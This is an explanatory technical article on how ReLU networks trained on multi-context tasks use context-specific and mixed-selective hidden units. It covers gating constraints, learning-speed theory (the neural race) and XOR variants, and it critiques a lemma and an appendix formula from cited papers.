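# Mixed selectivity and context-specific units in ReLU networks trained on several contexts

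## What are multi-context tasks, context-specific units and mixed-selective units?

In a multi-context task, the correct answer to an input depends on a cue that comes with it. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) describes a task of this kind, in which 32 volunteers saw pictures of trees and chose which ones to plant. The colour of the frame around the picture determined whether they should judge the tree by the density of its leaves or of its branches. The same tree could therefore be a good choice on one trial and a bad one on the next.

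Artificial neural networks can also learn such tasks. In this report, a context is an input cue that indicates which input-output rule applies to the current item. A network can reserve some of its internal units for each context, so that a unit active in one context is silent in the others. Alternatively, the same units can stay active in several contexts, and the later weights separate the answers. Researchers who trained small networks and examined their internal units have reported both outcomes.

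### A ReLU unit and its gate

The simplest networks at issue have a layer of inputs, one layer of hidden units and a layer of outputs. A hidden unit multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Call the sum h. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes h on unchanged when h is above zero and outputs zero otherwise. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, write this as a product:

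output = step(h) × h

Here step(h), the unit's gate, equals 1 when h is above zero and 0 otherwise. The unit is linear when its gate is 1 and outputs zero when its gate is 0. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, with no further nonlinearity.

In this form, the gates are the network's only nonlinearity. On any set of inputs for which no gate changes, the network multiplies the input by two fixed matrices, which is equivalent to multiplying it by one, so the network is linear on that set. A ReLU network is therefore a collection of linear networks, and the gates determine which one applies to each input. A unit's gating pattern is the list of inputs for which it is on. How a network handles its contexts depends largely on its units' gating patterns.

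### Items, contexts and the XOR problem

The task that Jarvis and colleagues study is a good running example. Each input names an item and a context. The item's code is one-hot, which means it is a list with one place per item, containing a 1 in the current item's place and zeros elsewhere. The context is coded the same way, and the network receives the two lists joined end to end. Every item occurs in every context, so eight items and three contexts give 24 inputs. The network must output the item's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. The items in this line of work are usually plants and animals, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with properties like "can move" or "has roots".

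Two items and two contexts are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose context A is about colour and context B is about habitat, and the output "yellow" must be active only when the item is the canary and the context is A.

| Input | Code (canary, salmon, A, B) | Target for "yellow" | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary in A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Salmon in A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
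| Canary in B | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Salmon in B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

A linear network in effect assigns one number to each item and one to each context, and its output is the sum of the item's number and the context's number. So whatever the weights are, the outputs for "canary in A" and "salmon in B" add up to the same total as the outputs for "salmon in A" and "canary in B", since each total contains all four numbers once. But the targets add up to 1 for one pair and 0 for the other, so the network cannot match them all. The fit with the smallest squared error misses every target by 0.25. Adding more linear layers does not help, because the product of their matrices is itself a single matrix.

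A cut-off at 0.5 would solve this particular case, because only the output for the canary in A exceeds it, but a cut-off does not work in every case. Suppose a single output means "yes", context A stands for the question "is it yellow?" and context B stands for "does it live in water?". The answer is yes for the canary in A and the salmon in B, and no for the canary in B and the salmon in A. This is the exclusive-or problem, or XOR. A linear network cannot solve it with any choice of weights or cut-off θ, because the two "yes" outputs would have to add up to more than 2θ and the two "no" outputs to at most 2θ, but in a linear network the two totals are equal.

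### Three ways for hidden units to solve it

The equality doesn't constrain ReLU units because they can output zero. For example, a hidden unit with a weight of 1 from the canary input, −1 from context B and 0 from the rest has a summed input of 1 for the canary in A and zero or less for the other three combinations, so it is on only for the canary in A. Another unit, with a weight of 1 from the salmon and −1 from context A, is on only for the salmon in B. The sum of the two units' outputs is the XOR answer.

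A context-specific unit is on in only one context, though it may well respond to several items there. For example, a unit might have weights of 0.5 from the canary, 0.3 from the salmon, 0.4 from context A and −0.8 from context B. Its summed inputs for the canary and salmon are then 0.9 and 0.7 in context A, and −0.3 and −0.5 in context B, so it is on for both animals in A and off for both in B. If the weight from B were −0.1 instead, the sums in B would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the unit would be on for every input.

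Units that are on in several contexts can also produce an answer that belongs to one context. How they do it is less obvious, and three contexts make it easiest to see. Let unit AB have activity 1 for the canary in contexts A and B and be off in context C (a weight of 1 from the canary and −1 from C will do this). Let units AC and BC follow the same scheme. Then set

yellow = ½ AB + ½ AC − ½ BC

For the canary, this gives ½ + ½ − 0 = 1 in context A, ½ + 0 − ½ = 0 in B, and 0 + ½ − ½ = 0 in C. The weighted sum is specific to context A, even though none of the three units is. The units depend on one another, because without BC the network would output "yellow" at half strength in both B and C.

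A network can also solve the tasks without any such scheme. If the hidden units have many different, effectively random combinations of item and context weights, their responses will vary so much that some weighted sum of them is likely to fit the targets. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) calls this solution unstructured. It is flexible, but the number of dimensions a fully unstructured code occupies grows exponentially with the number of variables, while the number for a code organised by context grows only linearly.

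Jarvis and colleagues use the term structured mixed selectivity for hidden layers in which the units overlap across contexts but still fall into a few groups, each with a regular gating pattern that is useful in more than one context. The units AB, AC and BC are a small example.

### Explicit and implicit modularity

Johnston and Fusi use the term explicit modularity for the case where each context has its own units. Suppose we plot each input as a point, with the activity of unit 1 on the horizontal axis and the activity of unit 2 on the vertical axis. The two items fall at (1, 0) and (3, 0) in context A, and at (0, 1) and (0, 3) in context B. Only unit 1 is active in context A, so its points lie on the horizontal axis. Only unit 2 is active in context B, so its points lie on the vertical axis.

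If we rotate the whole drawing by 45 degrees, enlarge it a little and slide it to the right until no activity is negative, the points for context A land at (5, 1) and (7, 3), and those for context B at (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both units are now active in both contexts, so neither is context-specific. Yet the two contexts still lie along perpendicular lines. An output that adds the two activities and subtracts 4 equals 2 and 6 for the items in context A, and 0 for both items in context B. This is implicit modularity, in which the same units take part in both contexts but each context has a separate direction in the joint activity. Johnston and Fusi point out that explicit modularity implies implicit modularity, but not the reverse.

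(The turned drawing illustrates the geometry only. A ReLU unit that is on for all four inputs of the running example simply adds its item weight to its context weight, so two such units could not place the points there. That would take a richer input code or an earlier nonlinear layer.)

### Where the term "mixed selectivity" comes from

Neurophysiologists call a neuron selective for a variable if its activity changes with that variable. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) divides neurons into three types. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several, and its activity is a weighted sum of its responses to each. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity also responds to several, but no weighted sum fits its activity because its response to one variable depends on the value of another. To test for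 nonlinear mixed selectivity, researchers fit a regression to the neuron's firing rate and check whether including products of variables improves the prediction.

Whether a unit counts as context-specific or mixed-selective depends on which variables the experimenter picked. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise, which one could describe equally well as mixed-selective or as purely selective for praise.

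Tye and colleagues trace the idea that mixing is useful to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early learning network whose intermediate layer had random connections to the inputs. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues brought mixed selectivity to wide attention with an analysis of neural recordings from monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects and their order, and then either recognise the sequence or recall it. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions. Many of the 237 neurons, all from the lateral prefrontal cortex, responded to combinations of these task features. One, for example, fired when a certain object came first, and fired more strongly when the test was recognition.

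The argument for such neurons is based on dimensionality, the smallest number of axes needed to locate all the activity patterns, one pattern per condition. Two stimuli and two contexts, labelled by S and C with values 0 or 1, give four conditions. If every neuron is purely selective for S or for C, these conditions form a flat rectangle in the space of activities, however many neurons there are. Neurons with linear mixed selectivity tilt the rectangle but leave it flat. A linear readout, a downstream neuron that compares a weighted sum of activities with a threshold, can divide the rectangle's corners into two classes in 14 of the 16 possible ways. The exceptions are XOR and its negation. Adding a neuron with activity r = 1 − S × C, as Tye and colleagues do, moves one corner out of the plane. The rectangle becomes a tetrahedron, and a linear readout can then make all 16 divisions. For example,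 the sum 3 − S − C − 2r is 1 when S and C are equal and 0 when they differ.

With more conditions, the share of classifications that need the extra dimensions grows quickly. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the monkeys' neural activity from the number of two-way classifications that a linear readout could perform. After they added artificial neurons modelled on the recorded ones, dimensionality reached the maximum of 24 in the delay after the second object. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity, it stayed below 8. Dimensionality fell on recall trials that the monkeys got wrong, although a decoder could still identify both objects from the activity. The fall disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the mixing. This correlation suggests that the lost dimensions caused the errors, but does not establish it.

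A trained network need not mix everything. High dimensionality requires neurons with diverse responses, but a network that performs only one task may need only a few specific combinations. Learning may even reduce dimensionality. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal neurons while two macaques learned an XOR rule on colour and shape from scratch. Early in learning, a decoder could read out colour, shape and their XOR combination. Decoding of colour and shape later declined, while decoding of the combination did not. The study used only two animals and recorded different neurons in each session, but the change fits the view that random mixing is useful before an animal knows the rule. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* proposes that mixed selectivity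 may also have causes that have little to do with flexible classification.

"Mixed selectivity" has a broader meaning in neurophysiology than in most discussions of ReLU networks and their contexts. In the neurophysiologist's sense, a ReLU unit that is on for every input of the running example has linear mixed selectivity, since it adds an item weight to a context weight. The context-specific unit that is on only for the canary in context A has *nonlinear* mixed selectivity, because its response to the canary depends on the context. In discussions of ReLU networks, "mixed-selective" usually means that a unit is on in several contexts, and the term has that meaning from here on unless stated otherwise.

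### Rich and lazy learning

Whether training shapes the hidden units at all depends largely on the initial weights. Large initial weights lead to lazy learning, in which the weights into the hidden layer stay close to their random starting values and training mainly fits the readout. Small initial weights usually lead to rich learning, in which training reshapes the hidden units to suit the task. However, *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that a network with small weights can still learn lazily if one layer's weights start out much larger than the other's. Flesch and colleagues compared lazy and rich learning in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which had to report a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but the rich networks ended with a more compact hidden code (six dimensions captured 95% of the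 variance, compared with nine in the lazy networks) and handled noisy inputs better. Most gating patterns in a lazy network are left over from the random start, so it is mainly in rich networks that the units can be said to have learned a strategy for handling contexts.

### Why the strategy matters for interpretation

Researchers who want to understand a trained network usually begin with single units. They record when a unit is active, label it, and silence it to see how performance changes. This works well if the units are context-specific, because the label is the context and silencing the group should impair performance only in that context. The same procedure is misleading for mixed-selective units such as AB, AC and BC. Each unit would get a label naming two contexts, and silencing BC would produce errors in B and C on a property that belongs to A. The right object of study is then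 the group of units that share a gating pattern, together with the other groups whose errors it cancels. Under implicit modularity, even the groups may be missing, and one has to search for directions in the joint activity.

Interpretability researchers face a related difficulty called polysemanticity, in which a unit responds to several seemingly unrelated features. Jarvis and colleagues connect it to mixed selectivity and argue that units that look mixed individually can still form orderly modules. It is harder to say how often interpretability researchers will find mixed or context-specific units. Jarvis and colleagues found no context-specific units in their ReLU networks trained on three contexts, whereas Johnston and Fusi found distinct groups of units for each context in networks trained on two contexts with low-dimensional inputs.

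## Which on/off patterns can a single ReLU unit produce?

A ReLU unit uses the same incoming weights to determine whether it is on and what value it outputs when it is on. This rules out some on/off patterns, however the network is trained.

### The summed input is an item weight plus a context weight

Because the item and context codes are one-hot, only two weights enter the sum. For item i in context k,

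h = aᵢ + cₖ

where aᵢ is the unit's weight from the item and cₖ its weight from the context. The unit is on when aᵢ + cₖ is above zero. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each unit's sum. Here a bias makes no new pattern possible, because every input contains exactly one context, and adding b to the sum is the same as adding b to every context weight.

Two items and two contexts give four inputs and therefore 16 conceivable patterns. A single unit can produce 14 of them.

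| The unit is on for | Number of patterns | Example weights (canary, salmon, A, B) | Sums (canary in A, salmon in A, canary in B, salmon in B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 1 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Every input | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One context | 2 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| One item | 2 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| One input | 4 | 2, 0, −1, −3 | 1, −1, −1, −3 |
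| Three inputs | 4 | 2, 0, 1, −1 | 3, 1, 1, −1 |
| A diagonal pair | 2 | none | impossible |

A diagonal pair is two inputs that share neither item nor context, such as the canary in A and the salmon in B. To be on for these two and off for the others, a unit would need weights that satisfy four conditions:

- canary + A > 0
- salmon + B > 0
- canary + B ≤ 0
- salmon + A ≤ 0

The first two conditions require the sum of all four weights to be positive, but the last two require it to be zero or negative, so no weights satisfy all four. The other diagonal pattern is impossible for the same reason. Both pairs of conditions add up to the same total, which is also why a linear network can't compute XOR, though here the constraint applies to the unit's gate instead of the network's output.

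The gate is a threshold on a weighted sum, like the linear readout described earlier, so it can make the same 14 divisions. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) lists them all. Eight of them, the one-input and three-input patterns in the table, differ from XOR or its complement at a single input.

### With more items and contexts, the patterns must be nested

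The condition for being on can also be written aᵢ > −cₖ. Each context sets a cut-off, and the unit is on for every item whose weight lies above it. Changing the context moves the cut-off but not the order of the items' weights. So for any two contexts, the sets of items that switch the unit on are nested, meaning that one contains or equals the other.

For example, no unit can be on for only the animals in context A and only the plants in context B. But a unit can be on for the canary, salmon, oak and rose in A, the two animals in B and only the canary in C if the items have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 and the contexts have weights of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The same method produces any nested arrangement. Each item's weight is the number of contexts in which it should switch the unit on. The contexts, ranked from the largest set of items that switch the unit on to the smallest, have weights of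 −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on.

One can also write a gating pattern as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each item and a column for each context. If two columns are not nested, each has a 1 where the other has a 0, and their entries in those two rows form a diagonal. A single unit can therefore produce any grid that has no diagonals, whatever its size. Mathematicians call such grids lonesum matrices, because the row and column totals alone determine every entry. *Acyclic orientations and poly-Bernoulli numbers* (2014) credits Ryser with the proof that a grid has no diagonals exactly when its totals determine it.

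This makes it possible to count the available gates exactly. Khera and Lundberg (2024), in *The distribution of the length of the longest path*, give the number of lonesum matrices with n rows and k columns as the sum, over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

(m!)² × S(n+1, m+1) × S(k+1, m+1)

where S(p, q) is the number of ways to divide p things into q non-empty groups. For eight items and three contexts the terms are 1, 1,785, 72,600 and 279,720.

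| Items | Contexts | Conceivable patterns | Patterns one unit can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 2 | 3 | 64 | 46 | 72% |
| 3 | 3 | 512 | 230 | 45% |
| 8 | 3 | 16,777,216 | 354,106 | 2% |

For any n inputs that span r dimensions, *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) gives an upper bound on the number of first-layer patterns, equal to twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n−1, 0) to C(n−1, r−1). The small case has four inputs that span three dimensions, so the bound is exactly 14. The larger case has 24 inputs that span ten dimensions, so the bound is about 3.4 million, nearly ten times the true number. The item-and-context code allows fewer patterns than inputs in general because each item weight recurs in every context.

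Both strategies are compatible with the nested rule. A unit that is on for all items in one context satisfies it, and so does a unit that is on for all items in two out of three contexts.

### Lemma 4.1 and the gap in its proof

Jarvis and colleagues propose a much tighter limit. According to their Lemma 4.1, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and this input code, a unit's gate either depends on the context alone or is on for a single input. With eight items and three contexts, there are 8 gates of the first kind and 24 of the second, so the lemma would leave 32 of the 354,106 patterns.

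The proof uses the two-by-two case. Jarvis and colleagues define a combined gate as one that differs between two items in the same context and between two contexts for the same item. They then assume that a unit with a combined gate is on for one diagonal pair and off for the other two inputs, derive the contradiction given above, and conclude that combined gates cannot exist. But a diagonal pattern is only one kind of combined gate. One-input patterns also meet the definition, and Jarvis and colleagues admit them as an edge case. Three-input patterns meet it too, but the proof does not cover them.

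The table's example shows that they are possible. With item weights of 2 and 0 and context weights of 1 and −1, the unit is off only for the salmon in B. In context B its gate depends on the item, and for the salmon it depends on the context. This counterexample does not come from the paper, but it can be checked with four additions. The lemma also does not cover the earlier three-context example's unit AB, which is on only for the canary in A and B.

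The standard textbook solution of XOR uses a unit that is on for three of the four input patterns. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) reproduces this solution from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning*. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units with summed inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. The first unit is on for every pattern except (0, 0), and the second is on only for (1, 1). The first unit's activity minus twice the second's gives the XOR answer.

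The lemma is therefore too strong as a statement about what a ReLU unit can do, though it may still describe what units do after training from small weights. When Jarvis and colleagues clustered the gates of networks trained on three contexts, the four clusters they settled on all followed context. The restriction to context gating therefore depends partly on which patterns training selects. The lemma's overstatement also affects their argument that only one gating scheme reproduces the network's learning curve, because they use the lemma to rule out some of the alternatives.

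### Gating by item is costly but possible

Jarvis and colleagues rule out gating by item with a separate argument. They reason that a unit that is on for the canary in every context contributes to the outputs in every context, so it cannot make a property appear in only one. This is correct for a single unit but not for several together, because their contributions can cancel in one context and not in another.

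A relabelling yields an example. In the two-by-two XOR problem, the items and the contexts play the same role, so exchanging their names turns any solution that gates by context into one that gates by item. Here is such a solution with four units:

| Weights (canary, salmon, A, B) | Canary in A | Salmon in A | Canary in B | Salmon in B | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −3, 1, −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
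| 3, −3, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1/6 |
| −3, 3, 1, −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −1/6 |
| −3, 3, −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1/3 |
| **Network output** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** | |

The first two units are on for the canary in both contexts, and the last two are on for the salmon in both. Each pair is a small linear network for one item, with the context as an ordinary input. The first pair's contributions to the output add up to 1 in context A and cancel in context B, and the second pair's do the reverse.

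Item gating fails when two items have the same gates throughout the network. For those two items, the output is again the sum of one number set by the item and another set by the context, so the network cannot compute XOR. If every item responds to the contexts in its own way, the network may need as many groups of units as there are items. Context gating needs only about as many groups as there are contexts. With eight items and three contexts, that is about three groups, where item gating may need eight. This difference does not make item gating impossible, and it does not establish that gradient descent will learn context gating.

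### Signed information takes a pair of units

With these inputs, a ReLU unit cannot produce the diagonals because its gate is a cut-off on a weighted sum. Jarvis and colleagues instead attribute the limit on gates to the unit using the same weights for its gate and for the value it passes on. But *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) describes a variant, the gated ReLU, that has separate weights for the two and whose gate is also such a cut-off, so it cannot produce the diagonals either. Sharing the weights does restrict the output. A gated ReLU can pass a negative number when it is on, but an ordinary ReLU cannot, because it is on only when its sum is positive.

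This matters when a network has to raise an output for one item and lower it for another. Suppose the correction should be +1 for the canary and −1 for the salmon in context A, and zero for both in B. One unit that is on for both animals in A cannot supply it, because both activities are positive and the same output weight multiplies them. Two units can:

- Unit P has weights of 1 from the canary, −1 from the salmon, 2 from A and −2 from B. Its activities in A are 3 and 1.
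- Unit Q has the opposite item weights and the same context weights. Its activities in A are 1 and 3.

Both units are off in B. In A, half of P minus half of Q gives 1 for the canary and −1 for the salmon, as required. The context weight of 2 keeps both units on in A, and its contribution cancels in the subtraction.

A unit's gate can follow context alone only if its weights from the "on" and "off" contexts differ by more than its largest and smallest item weights do. In P and Q, the context weights differ by 4 and the item weights by 2. If the item weights grew to 3 and −3 and the context weights stayed the same, P would be on for the canary in both contexts and never for the salmon. A unit can therefore switch from context gating to item gating during training even if its context weights don't change.

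### How a second hidden layer lifts the limit

A unit in a second hidden layer can have a diagonal gate because it receives the activities of first-layer units instead of the raw codes. Suppose one first-layer unit is on only for the canary in A and another is on only for the salmon in B, each with an activity of 1. A second-layer unit with a weight of 1 from each then has a summed input of 1 for those two inputs and 0 for the other two.

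The extra freedom depends on first-layer units switching off. If they are all on for every input, each outputs an item weight plus a context weight. Any weighted sum of these outputs is also an item term plus a context term, so the second-layer gates follow the same nested rule as before. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* therefore bounds the number of second-layer patterns for a fixed choice of first-layer gates, then multiplies by the number of possible choices.

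Jarvis and colleagues write that a second hidden layer removes the constraint of Lemma 4.1, and in principle it does make diagonal gates possible. But they also report that every first-layer unit in their two-hidden-layer networks stayed on for every input, so the second layer could not have produced a diagonal gate either.

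## How does training decide which gates a network ends up with?

In the networks that Jarvis and colleagues trained on three contexts, the units used only a few of the many possible gating patterns. One way to explain this is to fix the gates by hand, calculate how fast the network learns, and compare different choices of gates. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out the mathematics in *The Neural Race Reduction*, and Jarvis and colleagues applied it to ReLU networks. Other researchers follow individual units from their small random weights until their gates settle. Both approaches lead to the same measure of learning speed.

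### A network of switched linear parts

A gated deep linear network consists of linear layers with on/off switches. Saxe and colleagues define the activity of each layer as

activity = g × Σ (g_q × W_q × activity of the layer that q comes from)

where the sum runs over the incoming connections q, W_q is a weight matrix, and each gate g or g_q is usually 1 or 0. The experimenter chooses the gates for every input in advance. A ReLU unit's output, step(h) × h, has the same form, but its gate depends on weights that training changes.

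In a network with one hidden layer, all units that share a gating pattern form one pathway. If Wₚ holds the weights into pathway p and Vₚ the weights out of it, then

output(x) = Σₚ gₚ(x) Vₚ Wₚ x

A small example from Saxe and colleagues shows what the gates add. Each input is a pair of random numbers between −1 and 1, and the network must output the first number in context 1 and the second in context 2. A single pathway that is always on can do no better than output the average of the two numbers. With one pathway per context, the first learns the weights (1, 0) and the second learns (0, 1), which solves the task. The input contains no context cue because the gates supply that information.

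### The effective dataset of a pathway

Gradient descent changes a pathway's weights only on inputs for which the pathway is on. Two averages over the training set contain everything about the data that affects its learning:

- Σyx(p) = average of gₚ × y × xᵀ
- Σx(j, p) = average of gⱼ × gₚ × x × xᵀ

Here x is the input and y the target. The first average describes how the targets vary with the inputs while pathway p is on. The second describes how the inputs vary while pathways j and p are both on. Jarvis and colleagues call these statistics the pathway's effective dataset. For squared error and very small learning steps, the weights change according to

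τ dWₚ/dt = Vₚᵀ Eₚ and τ dVₚ/dt = Eₚ Wₚᵀ

with Eₚ = Σyx(p) − Σⱼ Vⱼ Wⱼ Σx(j, p)

The constant τ depends on the learning rate. Eₚ measures the error left on pathway p's inputs after summing the outputs of every pathway that is on with it. If one pathway has already learned part of the task, the others can learn only the rest. Pathways that are never on together learn independently, because Σx(j, p) is zero for them.

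The gates appear only in the two averages. Otherwise, these are the equations of an ordinary deep linear network, and researchers had already solved those for many tasks.

### How fast a pathway learns

The solution uses a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, and gives each pair a strength called its singular value. In the plant and animal data, for instance, one pair connects the difference between animals and plants with the properties "can move" and "has roots". Each pair is a mode of learning. If the weights line up with these directions, the matrix equations separate into equations for single numbers, which Saxe and colleagues call the neural race reduction:

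τ dBₑ/dt = Σₚ B₍ₚ without ₑ₎ × [S(p) − Σⱼ Bⱼ D(j, p)]

Bₑ contains the mode strengths in weight matrix e, and the first sum runs over all pathways through that matrix. The factor in front of the bracket is the product of the strengths in the rest of the pathway. S and D contain the singular values of the two averages.

With one hidden layer and no overlap between pathways, a mode has a strength u in the first layer and v in the second. Let s be its singular value in Σyx and d the variance of the input along its direction. Then

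τ du/dt = v(s − uvd) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uvd)

The mode's total strength is w = uv. By the product rule, τ dw/dt = (u² + v²)(s − wd). If both strengths start small, they stay nearly equal, so u² + v² is close to 2w and

τ dw/dt = 2w(s − wd)

The mode first grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ and then levels off at s/d. Starting from w₀, it reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/(d w₀) − 1)

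For example, if s and d are both 0.5, τ is 1 and w₀ is one millionth, the mode takes 11.6 units of time to reach 10% of its final strength but only another 4.4 to reach 90%. This is why small initial weights produce a long plateau in the loss and then a sudden drop. The input variance d affects the learning time only through the logarithm, so the time scales roughly as 1/s.

When the network has a single output, s is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its target, adding up these products over the inputs for which the pathway is on, and dividing by the size of the whole training set. Including another input therefore speeds up a pathway if that input's product points in roughly the same direction as the others, and slows it down if the products cancel. In the two-number example, s is about 0.24 for the shared pathway, which is always on, and 0.17 for a pathway that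 is on in one context, so the shared pathway learns faster even though it cannot solve the task by itself.

### The neural race

If several sets of pathways could reduce the same error, those that learn fastest remove most of it before the others have grown. Saxe and colleagues call this competition a neural race. They studied it in a routing task with M input domains and M output domains, where the network had to send the input from one chosen domain to one chosen output. Their network had two hidden layers, and its gates opened one set of input weights and one set of output weights at a time, while the weights between the hidden layers were always on.

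In this network, learning speed depends on both s and the number of pathways that share the weights. If training covers K output domains for each input domain, each set of input weights belongs to K pathways. The weights between the hidden layers belong to all K × M pathways and receive an update from every one, so they change about √M times as much as the outer weights.

The same task also allows a separate pathway for every route. Saxe and colleagues compared the options by the number of routes, P, that share one set of hidden weights. When training includes all M² routes, the learning rate is proportional to P/M² for the hidden weights and √P/M² for the outer weights. With ten domains (M = 10), the hidden weights learn 100 times faster under full sharing than under no sharing, and the outer weights learn ten times faster. They concluded that gradient descent favours shared representations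 where the task permits them.

Sharing also affected generalisation. When training included about 40% of the routes, the network also performed well on the rest. The result held for image datasets, with 1,600 combinations of rotated CIFAR-10 images and shuffled labels, and 10,000 combinations in an MNIST version.

This argument for sharing does not carry over directly to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because each hidden unit has one gating pattern. Its weights therefore belong to only one pathway, and the number of pathways gives no advantage. A pathway that is on in several contexts can learn faster only if the contexts' data agree enough to give it a larger s.

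### When a gated linear network matches a ReLU network

Jarvis and colleagues define a rectified linear network (ReLN) as a gated deep linear network that gives the same output as a particular ReLU network for every training input at every moment of training. Every ReLU network has such a match, because a gated network of the same size that starts from the same weights and copies each ReLU unit's gate at every step performs the same calculations.

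A match of this kind explains nothing by itself, because a network with 128 units might need 128 pathways, and their gates might change over time. The ReLN becomes useful when a few pathways with constant gates are enough. To find such cases, Jarvis and colleagues propose simple sets of gates or cluster the gates of trained units, then compare the learning curves. The definition requires more than matching loss curves, since networks with different outputs can have the same loss.

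### The XOR problem with a margin

A variant of XOR tests whether speed predicts the gates. Jarvis and colleagues add a third number to each input, which separates the two classes by a margin of 2Δ:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (1, −1, Δ) | 1 |
| (−1, 1, Δ) | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (1, 1, −Δ) | −1 |

When Δ is zero, this is the ordinary XOR problem. When Δ is above zero, a linear network can solve the task from the third number alone. A ReLU network could use two pathways, one for each class, or four pathways, one for each input. A unit with the weights (0, 0, 1) fits the two-pathway solution because it is on for exactly the two inputs with target 1. A unit whose weights equal one of the inputs fits the four-pathway solution as long as Δ is below √2, because it is then on for only that input.

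For the positive class, the two products of input and target are (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ). Their first two numbers cancel when added, so the sum is (0, 0, 2Δ), and dividing its length by four, the number of inputs, gives s = Δ/2. A pathway for one input avoids this cancellation but has only one product. Its s is the length of (1, −1, Δ) divided by four, or √(1/8 + Δ²/16).

| | Two pathways | Four pathways |
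|---|---|---|
| Singular value s | Δ/2 | √(1/8 + Δ²/16) |
| Input variance d | Δ²/2 | (2 + Δ²)/4 |
| Final strength s/d | 1/Δ | 1/√(2 + Δ²) |
| s at Δ = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| s at Δ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| Time to half strength at Δ = 0.5 | 29.0 | 17.9 |
| Time to half strength at Δ = 1 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

(The times assume τ = 1 and an initial strength of one millionth.)

At Δ = 0.5, the four-pathway network's rate is 1.5 times that of the two-pathway network. At Δ = 1, the two-pathway network's rate is about 15% higher. The two values of s are equal when 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. This crossing point is exact only for vanishingly small initial weights. With the initial strength used in the table, the two networks take equally long to reach half strength when Δ is about 0.87.

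The appendix by Jarvis and colleagues gives the wrong input variance for the four-pathway case. The printed value, 1/8 + Δ²/16, is the square of s and would make the loss formula end at −1.5, which is impossible for a squared error. The value (2 + Δ²)/4 brings the final loss to zero, and at Δ = 0 it agrees with the earlier solution of ordinary XOR by Saxe and colleagues. The correction doesn't change the crossing at 0.82, because the crossing depends only on s.

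Jarvis and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and very small initial weights over a range of margins. At each margin, the loss curve closely followed that of the faster of the two gated networks. The time to reach a loss of 0.2 did too, switching from matching one gated network to matching the other near the predicted margin.

For margins below the crossing, the ReLU network learned like the network with a separate pathway for each input, even though a linear solution existed. In this task, learning speed predicted the outcome better than a general preference for linear solutions would have. But the comparison included only two sets of gates and relied on loss curves. For ordinary XOR, Saxe and colleagues also looked at the weights of trained ReLU networks and found four types of unit, as the four-pathway scheme predicts.

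### What the theory assumes

The formula for the learning time requires the weights to line up with the directions in the data. Early work on deep linear networks assumed this alignment. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives it for two-layer linear networks with small random weights. All modes grow exponentially, and the one with the largest singular value s₁ soon dominates. If the initial weights have size ε, then by the time the leading mode reaches a size of about 1, the others are about ε to the power 1 − s₂/s₁, where s₂ is the next largest singular value. For ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.01 if s₂ is half of s₁, but about 0.4 if s₂ is 90% of s₁. Alignment is therefore poor when two modes have similar strengths and the initial weights are not extremely small.

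The predictions are less exact when the weights align poorly. In ReLU networks with two hidden layers, Jarvis and colleagues found that the weights aligned at different times in different runs. The loss curves varied across 100 runs, but the typical curves for the ReLU and gated networks still agreed closely.

The theory also requires Σyx and Σx to have the same input directions, which Jarvis and colleagues call mutual diagonalisability. This condition holds for the XOR task. When it fails, an extra matrix remains in the equations and mixes the modes. One can still simulate the reduced equations, but the simple formula for the learning time no longer applies.

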